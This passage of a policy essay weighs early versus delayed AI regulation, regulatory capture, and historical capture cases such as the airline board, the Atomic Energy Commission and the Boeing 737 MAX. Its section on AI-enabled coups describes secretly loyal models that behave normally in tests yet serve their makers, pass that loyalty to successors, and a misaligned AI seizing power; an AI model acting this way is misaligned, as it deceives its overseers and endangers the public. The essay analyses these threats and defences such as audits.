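One schedule in the paper devotes all computing power to safety first and then develops AI at the normal pace. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this schedule to keep both promises, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value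 of five years of AI services. These numbers depend on the accuracy of the scenario's inputs, which are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models why such a pause is hard to arrange. Two companies develop a technology whose progress raises their profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 2% and carry a 3% risk of disaster. The company would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where stopping together makes sense, because each knows that its rival will notice and do the same.

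If the news travels slowly enough, the companies may never stop, and disaster eventually becomes certain. The same happens if each company thinks the other is probably reckless. Voluntary delay therefore needs fast monitoring and a lot of trust.

### Regulators in the models

None of these models includes a regulator that gets worse during the wait. Acemoglu and Lensman compare what companies do with the choices of a planner who wants what is best for society. The planner in Gans's model withdraws AI as soon as it proves harmful. In practice, a captured government may refuse to withdraw a harmful technology, making it permanent even if it would be easy to switch off. Gans's irreversible case, which calls for more caution, would then apply.

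Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the results of the trial. This rules out the problem that Laffont and Tirole studied, in which an official helps a company by hiding evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues call regulatory capture "a significant risk" in their conclusion, but they don't include it in their model.

The regulator in *Technology Speed Limits* knows less than the company but always shares society's goals. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this regulator would have no reason to abandon the speed limit later, which addresses one way a policy can weaken. In an extension, going slowly allows time to build institutions, which they model as a chance that a harmful technology becomes harmless. They include no chance of the reverse, so institutions can improve during the wait but can't get worse.

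*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a regulator that commits to its rule in advance, so no one can persuade it to drop the rule later. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies and no regulator. A public body could do the monitoring the companies need, but a captured one that reported violations late would recreate the conditions for a race.

A model about learning can reasonably leave out capture, but these results don't show whether waiting is still worthwhile when the regulator may be captured.

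### An illustration with capture

The following numbers are invented to show how capture changes the calculation. They are not estimates for AI.

Suppose a rule costs society 10 and prevents all harm from a technology. Without the rule, a harmful technology does 40 of damage, 8 during the wait and 32 afterwards. At the end of the wait, everyone learns whether the technology is harmful. Let *p* be the probability that it is, and let *h* be the capture risk, the probability that the government can no longer pass the rule by the end of the wait.

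Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is harmful, society suffers 8 of damage during the wait, and then either pays 10 for the rule or, if the industry has captured the government, suffers another 32 of damage. The expected cost of waiting is

*p* × [8 + 10(1 − *h*) + 32*h*] = *p* × (18 + 22*h*)

At *p* = 0.5, waiting costs 9 + 11*h*. With no capture risk, waiting is better than acting now by only 1, because the chance of avoiding an unnecessary rule is worth 5 and the expected damage during the wait is 4. Waiting becomes worse once *h* exceeds about 9%. At *p* = 0.3, waiting costs 5.4 + 6.6*h*, and acting now is better only if *h* exceeds about 70%.

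A modest capture risk can make acting now better than waiting when the probability of harm, *p*, is about 50%, but it hardly matters when harm is fairly unlikely. If *p* is above about 56%, acting now is better even with no capture risk. If *p* is below 25%, waiting is better even if capture is certain, because the expected damage is less than the cost of the rule.

Early rules can be captured too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the industry captures the early rule and makes it useless, though society still pays for it. At *p* = 0.5, acting now then costs 14, the original 10 plus 4 in expected damage, and waiting is better unless *h* exceeds about 45%. At *p* = 0.3, acting now costs 12.4, while waiting costs at most 12 even if later capture is certain. People who fear that companies will write the first AI laws therefore have a strong argument for waiting, if they are right about the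 risk. But an industry that can capture a new regulator may well be able to capture a later one, so the choice depends on how much the risk changes over time.

The illustration favors waiting in one respect, because in it lawmakers always learn the truth. If companies control what the government finds out, lawmakers may know no more after waiting than they did before. In that case, at *p* = 0.5 and with a perfectly reliable early rule, waiting would lead to an expected loss of 14 even if *h* was zero, since society would suffer 4 of expected damage and still need the rule.

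### Waiting to build

The same reasoning applies to delaying the technology itself. If AI is delayed because institutions aren't fit to govern it, the delay helps only if those institutions are likely to improve.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments today would have a 30% chance of mishandling a powerful AI system, and that mishandling it would do 100 units of damage. A pause would lose 4 units of benefits. If reforms succeed during the pause, the chance of mishandling falls to 20%, but if the industry captures the institutions, it rises to 40%. If reform and capture are equally likely, the average risk stays at 30%, so society loses the 4 units without reducing the risk. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of successful reform is above 70%.

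Safety research may also advance during a pause, even if governments don't improve, and this is the main benefit of pausing in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is about people alive today, some of whom would die during a delay, before any benefits arrive. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Bostrom compares the safety gained from another month with the exposure to danger during that month. For instance, if running today's models carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe per month, and a month of research would cut the risk from the next model by a full percentage point, it is worth waiting another month. Once a month of research cuts that risk by only 0.3 points, the pause should end.

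In a version of Bostrom's model with several phases, a late pause can be worth more than an early one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* suggests this may be because research is more productive when the models are more advanced, and less of what it finds will be out of date by the time the most dangerous models arrive. But a late pause gives less protection against earlier dangers. Capture adds another drawback, because a government that plans a late pause must still be able to impose it on companies that may by then be much richer and more influential.

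### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while spending as much as necessary to prepare for it. They start from the possibility that AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but Winter and Bullock think a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to handle information takes years, so governments have to start before the need is obvious.

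Their proposals include:

- making companies report safety information to the government and publish some of it, with outside audits later;
- protecting employees who reveal serious risks, even if nobody has broken a law;
- paying for government testing of models and for much better salaries;
- improving security at AI companies, so that foreign governments can't steal their models;
- letting agencies update legal definitions as the technology changes.

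Most of these measures would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to argue for flexible definitions. The bill would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

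They also oppose overriding state AI laws before Congress decides what should replace them. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would be unlikely to fill the gap soon or reverse a mistake.

Winter and Bullock answer the objection that a government with new regulatory tools will look for excuses to use them. They accept that this could happen, but reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that most of the paper's proposals provide information and staff, with few new powers. They also answer the objection that flexible rules written by agencies are less democratic than laws. They agree there is a tension, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something drastic in a crisis, such as taking over AI development in a secret national project.

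Winter and Bullock take the danger of government abuse more seriously, so they don't propose wider emergency powers. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The same powers might be needed in a real emergency, and Winter and Bullock admit they have no full solution. One of their suggestions is to let governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

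They argue that relying on private certifying bodies would still require somebody to license those bodies and deal with companies that refuse to cooperate. They tell supporters of much stricter rules that these measures are politically achievable now and don't prevent anyone from campaigning for more.

Winter and Bullock don't discuss regulatory capture as a separate objection, although parts of their plan could reduce it and others could make it worse. Reporting, testing and protection for whistleblowers would reduce the advantage that companies get from knowing more than the government. But Winter and Bullock also want agencies to recruit from the private sector, and suggest a reserve of industry experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. That would bring in badly needed knowledge, but also people who may share the companies' outlook or hope to work for them again.

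Preparation can still be worthwhile. In the illustration with *p* = 0.5, suppose the capture risk during the wait is 30%, and preparations that cost 1 would reduce it to 10%. Waiting would cost 12.3 without the preparations and 11.1 with them. If the early rule has a 20% chance of being useless, acting now costs 14, so preparing and waiting is the best of the three choices. If the early rule is reliable, acting now costs 10 and is the best choice.

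The preparations also have to last until the government needs them. The Biden-era reporting rule was modest, and AI companies had not objected to its basic idea, but the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

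## Why advanced AI might weaken the checks on power

Regulatory capture does less lasting harm when people outside the industry and the agency can resist it. Voters can punish a government after a scandal, workers can strike, and courts can overturn unlawful decisions. Rival companies can fund the other side, and officials can refuse orders. If these checks still work after ten years of bad AI policy, a country can repair much of the damage. Several researchers argue that advanced AI could weaken these checks. These arguments are mostly predictions, and each includes at least one doubtful step.

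### When governments no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without anyone seizing power. People influence governments and markets deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence simply because others need them. Labour has received about 60% of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output. A government that neglects its people's health and education collects less tax, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse.

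States that live mainly on oil money need their citizens less. Their governments don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and can spend the money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lived on taxes from AI profits to become similarly unresponsive. The argument has four main premises:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
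2. AI will be able to replace most of what they depend on.
3. Competition will push them to use it, because firms and countries that keep people in charge will fall behind.
4. Votes, laws and culture won't make up for the lost leverage.

If all four are true, people gradually lose the ability to influence the decisions that shape their lives, and can't get it back.

A government that depends on taxing AI profits could also block regulation even if AI companies haven't captured it. Suppose taxes on those profits supplied half of its revenue. A safety rule that cut the profits by 10% would cost the government 5% of its revenue, so the finance ministry might oppose the rule even if no company had lobbied against it.

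The fourth premise is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues defend it by pointing out that those with power in one area can use it to gain power in another. Tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to influence the law and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same to prevent limits on automation. If the government instead taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would rely on it for money when it no longer needed them.

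But retired people do little paid work, and democratic governments still compete for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So political rights can survive some loss of economic leverage where institutions are already strong, although these governments still need most adults to work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes things worse. People who feel threatened by a technology organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have used strikes to demand limits on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may cope better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly, so a loss of control in one country need not spread everywhere.

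Workers have resisted new machines, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Workers therefore have the most bargaining power before AI can replace them, which is a reason to establish legal protections early.

Handing decisions to AI doesn't necessarily mean losing control permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A tax office that uses AI to assess returns can switch back if it still employs inspectors who know the work, but its legal right to do so would be of little use if it had dismissed them all ten years earlier.

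### Coups with few accomplices

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn the government. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Hadshar summarises the main routes in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. An army might train its AI systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law. Hackers might take control of many military systems at once. Or a company might make a model secretly loyal to the company's executives, so that it behaves normally in every test but serves them when they need it. Such a model could pass this loyalty on to later models that it helps to train.

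For the plan to work, the armed forces must depend on AI that can use force without human approval. The plotters must gain control of enough of these systems without anyone noticing, and everyone else must fail to stop them in time.

Small groups have sometimes seized power. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Small forces can succeed when other units stay out of the fight because they are afraid, confused or convinced that the plotters have already won. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and controlling one government falls far short of controlling the world.

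The weakest premise is that nobody would notice a model's hidden objectives. Researchers have trained models with such objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes the early examples as very basic and easy to detect. Testers can try a model in many situations, examine its internal workings and search its training data. *How to make the future better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also proposes that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that plotters would have to compromise several systems. These defences assume that auditors get enough access and that their tools can catch a company with much better AI than theirs, and a captured regulator might never demand the audits.

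The plotters would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* argues that they couldn't easily use people to control it during the coup. If the AI was misaligned, pursuing goals its users didn't intend, the coup could make it very easy for the AI to take power. That risk may deter some plotters, but it makes any attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

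### A lead that widens

Competition limits what a company can do with its power. Customers can leave, and rivals have a reason to reveal what the company is hiding. This check could fail if AI takes over AI research. Models would then build better models, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion, and the first company to reach that point might pull far ahead of the others.

A simple calculation shows why a short lead could matter. Suppose the capability of the best AI, measured in some suitable way, doubles every *d* months, and one company is *L* months ahead. Its advantage over its nearest rival is then

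2^(*L*/*d*)

If AI capability doubles every six months, a company with a six-month lead has AI twice as capable as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable. But if rivals learn to copy each advance within a month, the lead shrinks to one month and the company's AI is again only twice as capable.

The danger therefore arises only if progress speeds up sharply, rivals stay months behind, and the leader can turn its advantage into political power before anyone can respond. The second condition looks the least likely to hold, because employees change jobs and competitors can study any model that a company sells. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* forecasts that the leading developers' advantage will fade. But the leader can slow copying by keeping its best models private, and companies already use some models internally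 without releasing them.

How much power a lead would bring is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour, so a company might earn trillions if it had even a temporary monopoly on AI that could do most of this work. If the company kept growing faster than everyone else for long enough, it would own nearly everything.

80,000 Hours says that to outgrow the rest of the world, a company or country would in practice have to start with more than half of the world's output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No country currently produces more than a quarter of world output, and the revenue of Walmart, the largest company by revenue, equals about 0.6% of it. Outgrowing everyone else therefore seems unlikely, but a company could dominate one country's politics with far less.

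### Cheaper persuasion

Elections are a weaker check if the people in power can easily change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that can pay to shift public opinion, which AI is making cheaper. In each period the elite wants one of two policies, and it can't predict which it will want next time. It can enact its choice only if at least half the public agrees. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones, and opinion stays where the elite left it until the next period.

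Kunievsky proves that a single elite does best by either leaving opinion alone or moving it closer to 50–50, because a small push is enough to create a majority for either policy when opinion is near an even split.

In an example with invented numbers, getting its way is worth 1 to the elite, shifting public opinion by 10 percentage points costs 0.25, and shifting it by 20 points costs 1. This year the elite wants policy A, which 60% of the public supports, but there is an even chance that it will want policy B next year. If the elite does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of having to spend 0.25 next year to shift opinion towards B, an average cost of 0.125. If it spends a little now to reduce support for A to about 57%, the average total cost falls to about 0.08. The elite therefore gains by weakening the majority for the policy it currently wants, because it still gets A this year and can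 switch to B at a lower cost next year.

Kunievsky proves that cheaper persuasion makes a single elite move opinion toward an even split faster. For example, if 90% of the public supported A, the elite would leave opinion alone because moving it would cost too much. But if persuasion became ten times cheaper, the elite would reduce support to about 77%.

The result is less certain when two elites with opposite policy goals take turns in office. A divided public is easy for the elite in power to steer, but also easy for its rival to win over at the next turn. So the elite in power may prefer to build a majority too large for its rival to reverse. In the example, neither elite would find it worthwhile to shift opinion by more than 20 points. Competition may therefore lead an elite that wants A and starts with 65% support to raise it to just over 70%, making the public more united.

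If persuasion became ten times cheaper, this strategy would fail because winning over half of a unanimous public would cost only 0.625, so no majority would be safe. Kunievsky simulated two elites over the long run, so those results hold only for the values tested. When persuasion was expensive, the elites often left a united public alone. When it was very cheap, opinion moved toward an even split. Between these extremes, cheaper persuasion could increase or reduce division.

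When the public is split 50–50, whichever elite is in office can enact the policy it wants with almost no effort, so public opinion no longer limits it. The remaining check is that the two elites take turns in office. Kunievsky assumes they alternate on a fixed schedule, so neither can use persuasion to stay in power.

The model also leaves out some of the public's defences, such as an independent press and opposition campaigns. Only the elite in power can shift opinion. This elite need not be selfish, since a well-meaning government might also want to persuade people to accept a policy. In the model, "polarization" means only an even split in opinion, which can exist without hostility between the two sides.

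80,000 Hours describes a more direct danger to regulation. As people rely more on AI for advice, that advice might favour the companies that built the AI, either because they trained it to or because nobody checked for bias. A legislator who asks a chatbot whether AI companies need stricter rules is getting advice from a product made by one of those companies. If most legislators and their staff used the same few systems, even a slight bias could become a powerful form of information capture.

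### Facial recognition in China

The main empirical study of AI and political control covers an older technology, facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the technology strengthened the Chinese government and whether the government's purchases helped the industry. They combined news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They also identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and collected records of the software they registered.

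Beraja and colleagues first compared each prefecture (a large local government area) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police and other security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests the increase was mostly a response to it.

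Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues predicted local unrest from the weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. A thunderstorm can affect whether a protest takes place, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software months later. With this method the effect was larger, between about 0.35 and 0.38. However, the figure depends on how the computer randomly divides the data, and the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24. The evidence that unrest led to purchases is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular effect size.

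The technology also appeared to suppress unrest. Weather that usually encouraged unrest did so less in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Agencies that bought more AI went on to hire fewer police and moved toward skilled desk jobs. This fits the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that AI will let governments keep order with fewer people, although the remaining officers can still refuse orders.

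The companies benefited too. Beraja and colleagues found that firms that won their first security contract in a place with above-average recent unrest were producing about 10 more software products two years later, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the new software was for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, though exports were rare, with only 176 deals among all the companies. Unrest led the government to buy AI, which helped it control later unrest and helped the industry develop more AI.

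Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. They infer a political motive from the timing and location of a contract, and they count software products without measuring how important each one was. Courts and elections were also already weak checks on the government in China, so the study can't show whether facial recognition would do similar damage in a democracy.

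Its data end before chatbots became widespread. Later work has looked at AI's influence on what people read and believe, as Kunievsky's model does. Jedlička cites tests from 2025 in which some Chinese models refused to answer politically sensitive questions, in line with the country's rules on AI content. Chatbots can evidently help a government control information, but these refusals don't show whether such control reduces unrest.

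### How the dangers combine

Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours describes how these dangers could reinforce each other. A company that gets rich from AI can buy political influence and use its control over information to hide what it is doing. If it then gains control of a government, it can get richer and hide more. Hadshar expects the combination to be more dangerous than any one process, though the experts consulted for the article disagree about which matters most.

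The argument assumes that AI will let a few people do work that now requires thousands or millions. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed the cooperation of the 130,000 people it employed at its peak. The argument also assumes that those who control the best AI will be able to turn it into political power, and that everyone else will fail to stop them. If all three assumptions hold, a very small group could end up making all the important decisions about the future.

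Such a group might be very hard to remove. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. Dictators eventually die, but an AI system could keep carrying out their wishes. And if one state dominated the world, no foreign power could threaten it.

The weakest premise is that everyone else would fail to act. Almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, and they have money, votes and armies to resist it with. Hadshar answers that AI may advance too quickly for institutions to respond, that companies and governments may keep their most advanced work secret, and that people may get misleading advice from their own AI systems. These are plausible reasons for a slow response, but it is much harder to show that the response would come too late. Hadshar also says that extreme concentration is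 far from guaranteed.

Concentrated power would not necessarily be a catastrophe, but Hadshar finds the reasons for optimism unconvincing because good treatment would depend entirely on the rulers' goodwill. AI might create so much wealth that even people with no political power lived well. Rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture their opponents, and they might be kind and competent. But when nobody could restrain the Khmer Rouge, it murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. Even under good rulers, the public would have no reliable way to correct a serious mistake.

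### The case for some central authority

Dividing power among many AI developers has dangers of its own. If dozens of companies and governments had AI that could help design a biological weapon, one careless or malicious user might cause a disaster. A single developer could control access more easily and wouldn't have to neglect safety to stay ahead of competitors. If one country held all the power, wars between great powers would end.

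80,000 Hours accepts that this is a real trade-off but replies that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same risks without putting one group in charge. Competition to become the sole developer might also be even more reckless than today's, because the loser would have much more to lose. Some measures reduce both dangers. An audit can find a secret loyalty as well as a goal the developer never intended. A company can keep a dangerous model from the public while giving legislators and independent auditors access, so that it isn't the only one who understands what the model can do.

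A ban on superintelligence would avoid the dangers that depend on such systems, but like any halt, it would need a powerful authority to enforce it. The danger from this authority would depend on its powers. An inspectorate that counted AI chips and reported to several governments would have much less power than an agency that decided who could train a model.

A ban on superintelligence would also leave less capable AI in use. The Chinese police in Beraja and colleagues' study needed only facial recognition, and companies could replace many workers without superintelligence. Stronger government control over AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but can make it easier for officials to do so. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has made this concern more concrete. To guard against both risks, a country has to give courts and legislators enough access and expertise to check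 the officials who supervise the companies.

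## Past cases of capture and the safeguards drawn from them

Three of the best-documented American cases of alleged capture concern airline fares, nuclear power and the Boeing 737 MAX. In each, critics accused the regulator of favouring the companies it oversaw, and reform eventually followed. How long reform took and what prompted it are relevant to whether a country can safely govern AI late and repair the damage afterwards.

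### Four decades without a new major airline

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between cities in different states, and their fares needed its approval. It let in no new major airline, as Stigler complained. Airlines on the same route generally charged the same price.

When one board controls every seller, it is hard to tell whether prices are too high. California and Texas allowed a comparison because some airlines there flew only within the state, outside the board's control. They flew large aircraft similar to those of the regulated airlines and often charged less. In 1972 the economist Theodore Keeler used one of them, Pacific Southwest Airlines, to estimate what the big airlines would have charged with less regulation.

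In *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, Congress's auditors at the GAO checked and extended Keeler's work. They estimated that between 1969 and 1974 passengers paid 22% to 52% too much, or about $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year, for a six-year total of $8 billion to $11 billion. The auditors warned that these were rough, long-run figures, and that cheaper travel would have meant fuller planes and perhaps fewer flights on some routes.

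Much of the money probably didn't end up as profit. Airlines couldn't undercut each other, so they competed by flying more often, and in 1969 they filled only about half their seats. The board's founding law also required it to develop the industry and prevent destructive competition, so its members could sincerely believe they were doing their job. The estimates are good evidence that the public lost out, but they don't establish that the airlines deliberately brought this about, which Carpenter and Moss would require before calling it capture.

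The system ended without a disaster forcing the change. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in early 1975 after the board proposed guidelines that would have ended cheap charter fares across the Atlantic. The acting transportation secretary testified in favour of deregulation, and later recalled in an article for FindLaw that President Ford's administration was already working on a proposal. A review committee set up by the board also recommended deregulation. Some politicians preferred milder changes. In *Floor Remarks on Airline Reform*, Inouye (1977) told the airline pilots' association that improvements were possible within the existing structure. President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed in 1985.

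Airline reform needed a determined senator, support from presidents of both parties, and officials willing to give up their own powers. Evidence from airlines that flew only within California or Texas also helped, and it would not have existed if the Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled flights within states too. State AI laws could provide similar comparisons, but federal preemption would remove them.

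### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from their hazards. American officials feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, but electricity companies hesitated because costs were high and profits distant. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000), an official history, says that AEC officials found it easier to assume that safety problems would be solved than that anyone would build reactors.

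In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A panel of outside experts advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential. It then granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no harmful release of radiation followed.

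After the dispute, the committee's staff considered assigning the promotion and regulation of nuclear power to separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead required public hearings and publication of the experts' reports.

Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. The AEC also moved money from safety research on existing reactor types to developing new ones. In tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped before it reached a model reactor core. The model was only nine inches long, while a real core was twelve feet, so the result might not have applied to working power stations. But the AEC tried to keep it from the public, and even withheld it from the congressional committee,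 while it hurried to write new rules.

Walker's account only partly fits the idea of weakening capture. Companies did apply pressure; General Electric, for example, threatened to stop work on a power station unless the government helped to insure reactors. But Congress had made promoting nuclear power part of the AEC's job, and the agency was often keener on it than the industry was. The agency also sometimes acted against the industry's wishes, as in 1971, when it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from power stations by a factor of about 100 despite companies' protests.

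By the energy crisis of 1973 and 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had lost much of the public's trust, and a federal court had ruled that its approach to environmental reviews made "a mockery" of the law. During the crisis, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license power stations faster. Critics of nuclear power also wanted the AEC split, but because they thought it neglected safety. President Ford signed the law dividing the agency in October 1974, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). In 1957, Congress had adopted milder reforms instead of dividing it.

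The split didn't immediately change how regulators thought. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude survived in its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One of the agency's own commissioners called it "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The damaged reactor had received its operating licence 13 months before the accident, with safety issues still unresolved. Earlier studies had repeatedly criticised the agency, with little effect. The presidential commission recommended restructuring it completely under a single administrator from outside the agency.

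### Boeing employees doing the regulator's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and for decades it has delegated some of the work to employees of the manufacturers. In March 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. One faulty sensor could trigger the software. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

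Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing withheld a simulator test result from the FAA, its customers and 737 MAX pilots. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose the software's unexpected activation, a situation the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. This resembles the situation Laffont and Tirole studied, except that Boeing hid the evidence without an official's help.

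The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General was more cautious. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did too little to protect the independence of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of the plane's flight control software until after the first 737 MAX crash. These findings suggest that a company can follow the established process and still sell a deadly product if the regulator relies on the company to identify the dangers.

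The harm from delay is unusually clear in this case. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, and less than five months later a second crash killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. The aircraft was then grounded for 20 months, according to the Insurance Journal (2021). Boeing lost billions of dollars, so even the company would have been better off with a stricter regulator.

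In late 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation but didn't end it. The Senate Commerce Committee described in a report an FAA investigation into continuing pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work. In a February 2022 letter, the House Transportation Committee complained that the FAA was reluctant even to consider civil penalties over the 737 MAX.

### A regulator that grew stronger

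The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained power after two drug disasters. A liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans in 1937, and the following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. But a company could start selling a drug after a fixed period unless the FDA objected.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking for better safety data despite repeated pressure from the company. Doctors then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959 and had a bill before Congress, but the bill had lost several of its main provisions. When newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, public alarm revived the bill's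 safety measures. By October Congress had required companies to prove that drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them.

The drug industry still got part of what it wanted, since Kefauver's proposals to lower prices by weakening drug patents were dropped. As Peltzman pointed out, the cost of proving that a drug works also favours large companies. But the FDA became much stronger within months, because one official had used the agency's existing powers and Kefauver had a bill ready.

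### What the cases imply about waiting

Reform came in every case, which counts against the view that capture is permanent. But it took 40 years for the airlines and 20 for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The harm from high airfares stops when fares fall, but if an AI company released a dangerous model that anyone could copy, a reform 20 years later would not undo the release.

The FAA was reformed only after a disaster, though airline reform didn't need one. The AEC lost its position gradually, through a court defeat, bad publicity and an energy crisis, and its successor faced demands for an overhaul after an accident. A government that waits to regulate AI until the danger is obvious may therefore get its chance only after serious harm. It will act faster if someone has already prepared a law.

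These cases also give advocates of early regulation reason to worry. The Civil Aeronautics Board began its work when the airline industry was tiny; American airlines carried about 230 times as much traffic in 1974 as in 1939. The AEC started writing safety rules before any private commercial reactor was running. Starting early protected neither agency from capture, much as Dickinson would expect. But Congress had ordered both to promote the industries they regulated, and had let the board shut out new airlines. Those decisions by Congress may have done more damage than the timing, though two agencies are too few to separate the effects.

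Nobody can use famous failures to estimate how common capture is. Crashes and scandals produce hearings, lawsuits and official histories, while few people write books about an agency that does its job. Suppose 10 agencies out of 100 are captured, and researchers study eight of those and only four of the other 90. Two-thirds of the published cases would then involve capture, although only a tenth of the agencies were captured. The same bias may make capture look easier to reverse than it is, because researchers can miss an agency whose capture nobody exposed. The FDA's history shows that an agency can grow stronger, but not how often this happens.

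### An expert agency for AI

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency covering AI and the technology markets around it. AI companies depend on cloud computing, search engines and personal data, which Congress never properly regulated. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare relying on old laws written for other industries to hasty programming, where each patch makes the next one harder. The proposed agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

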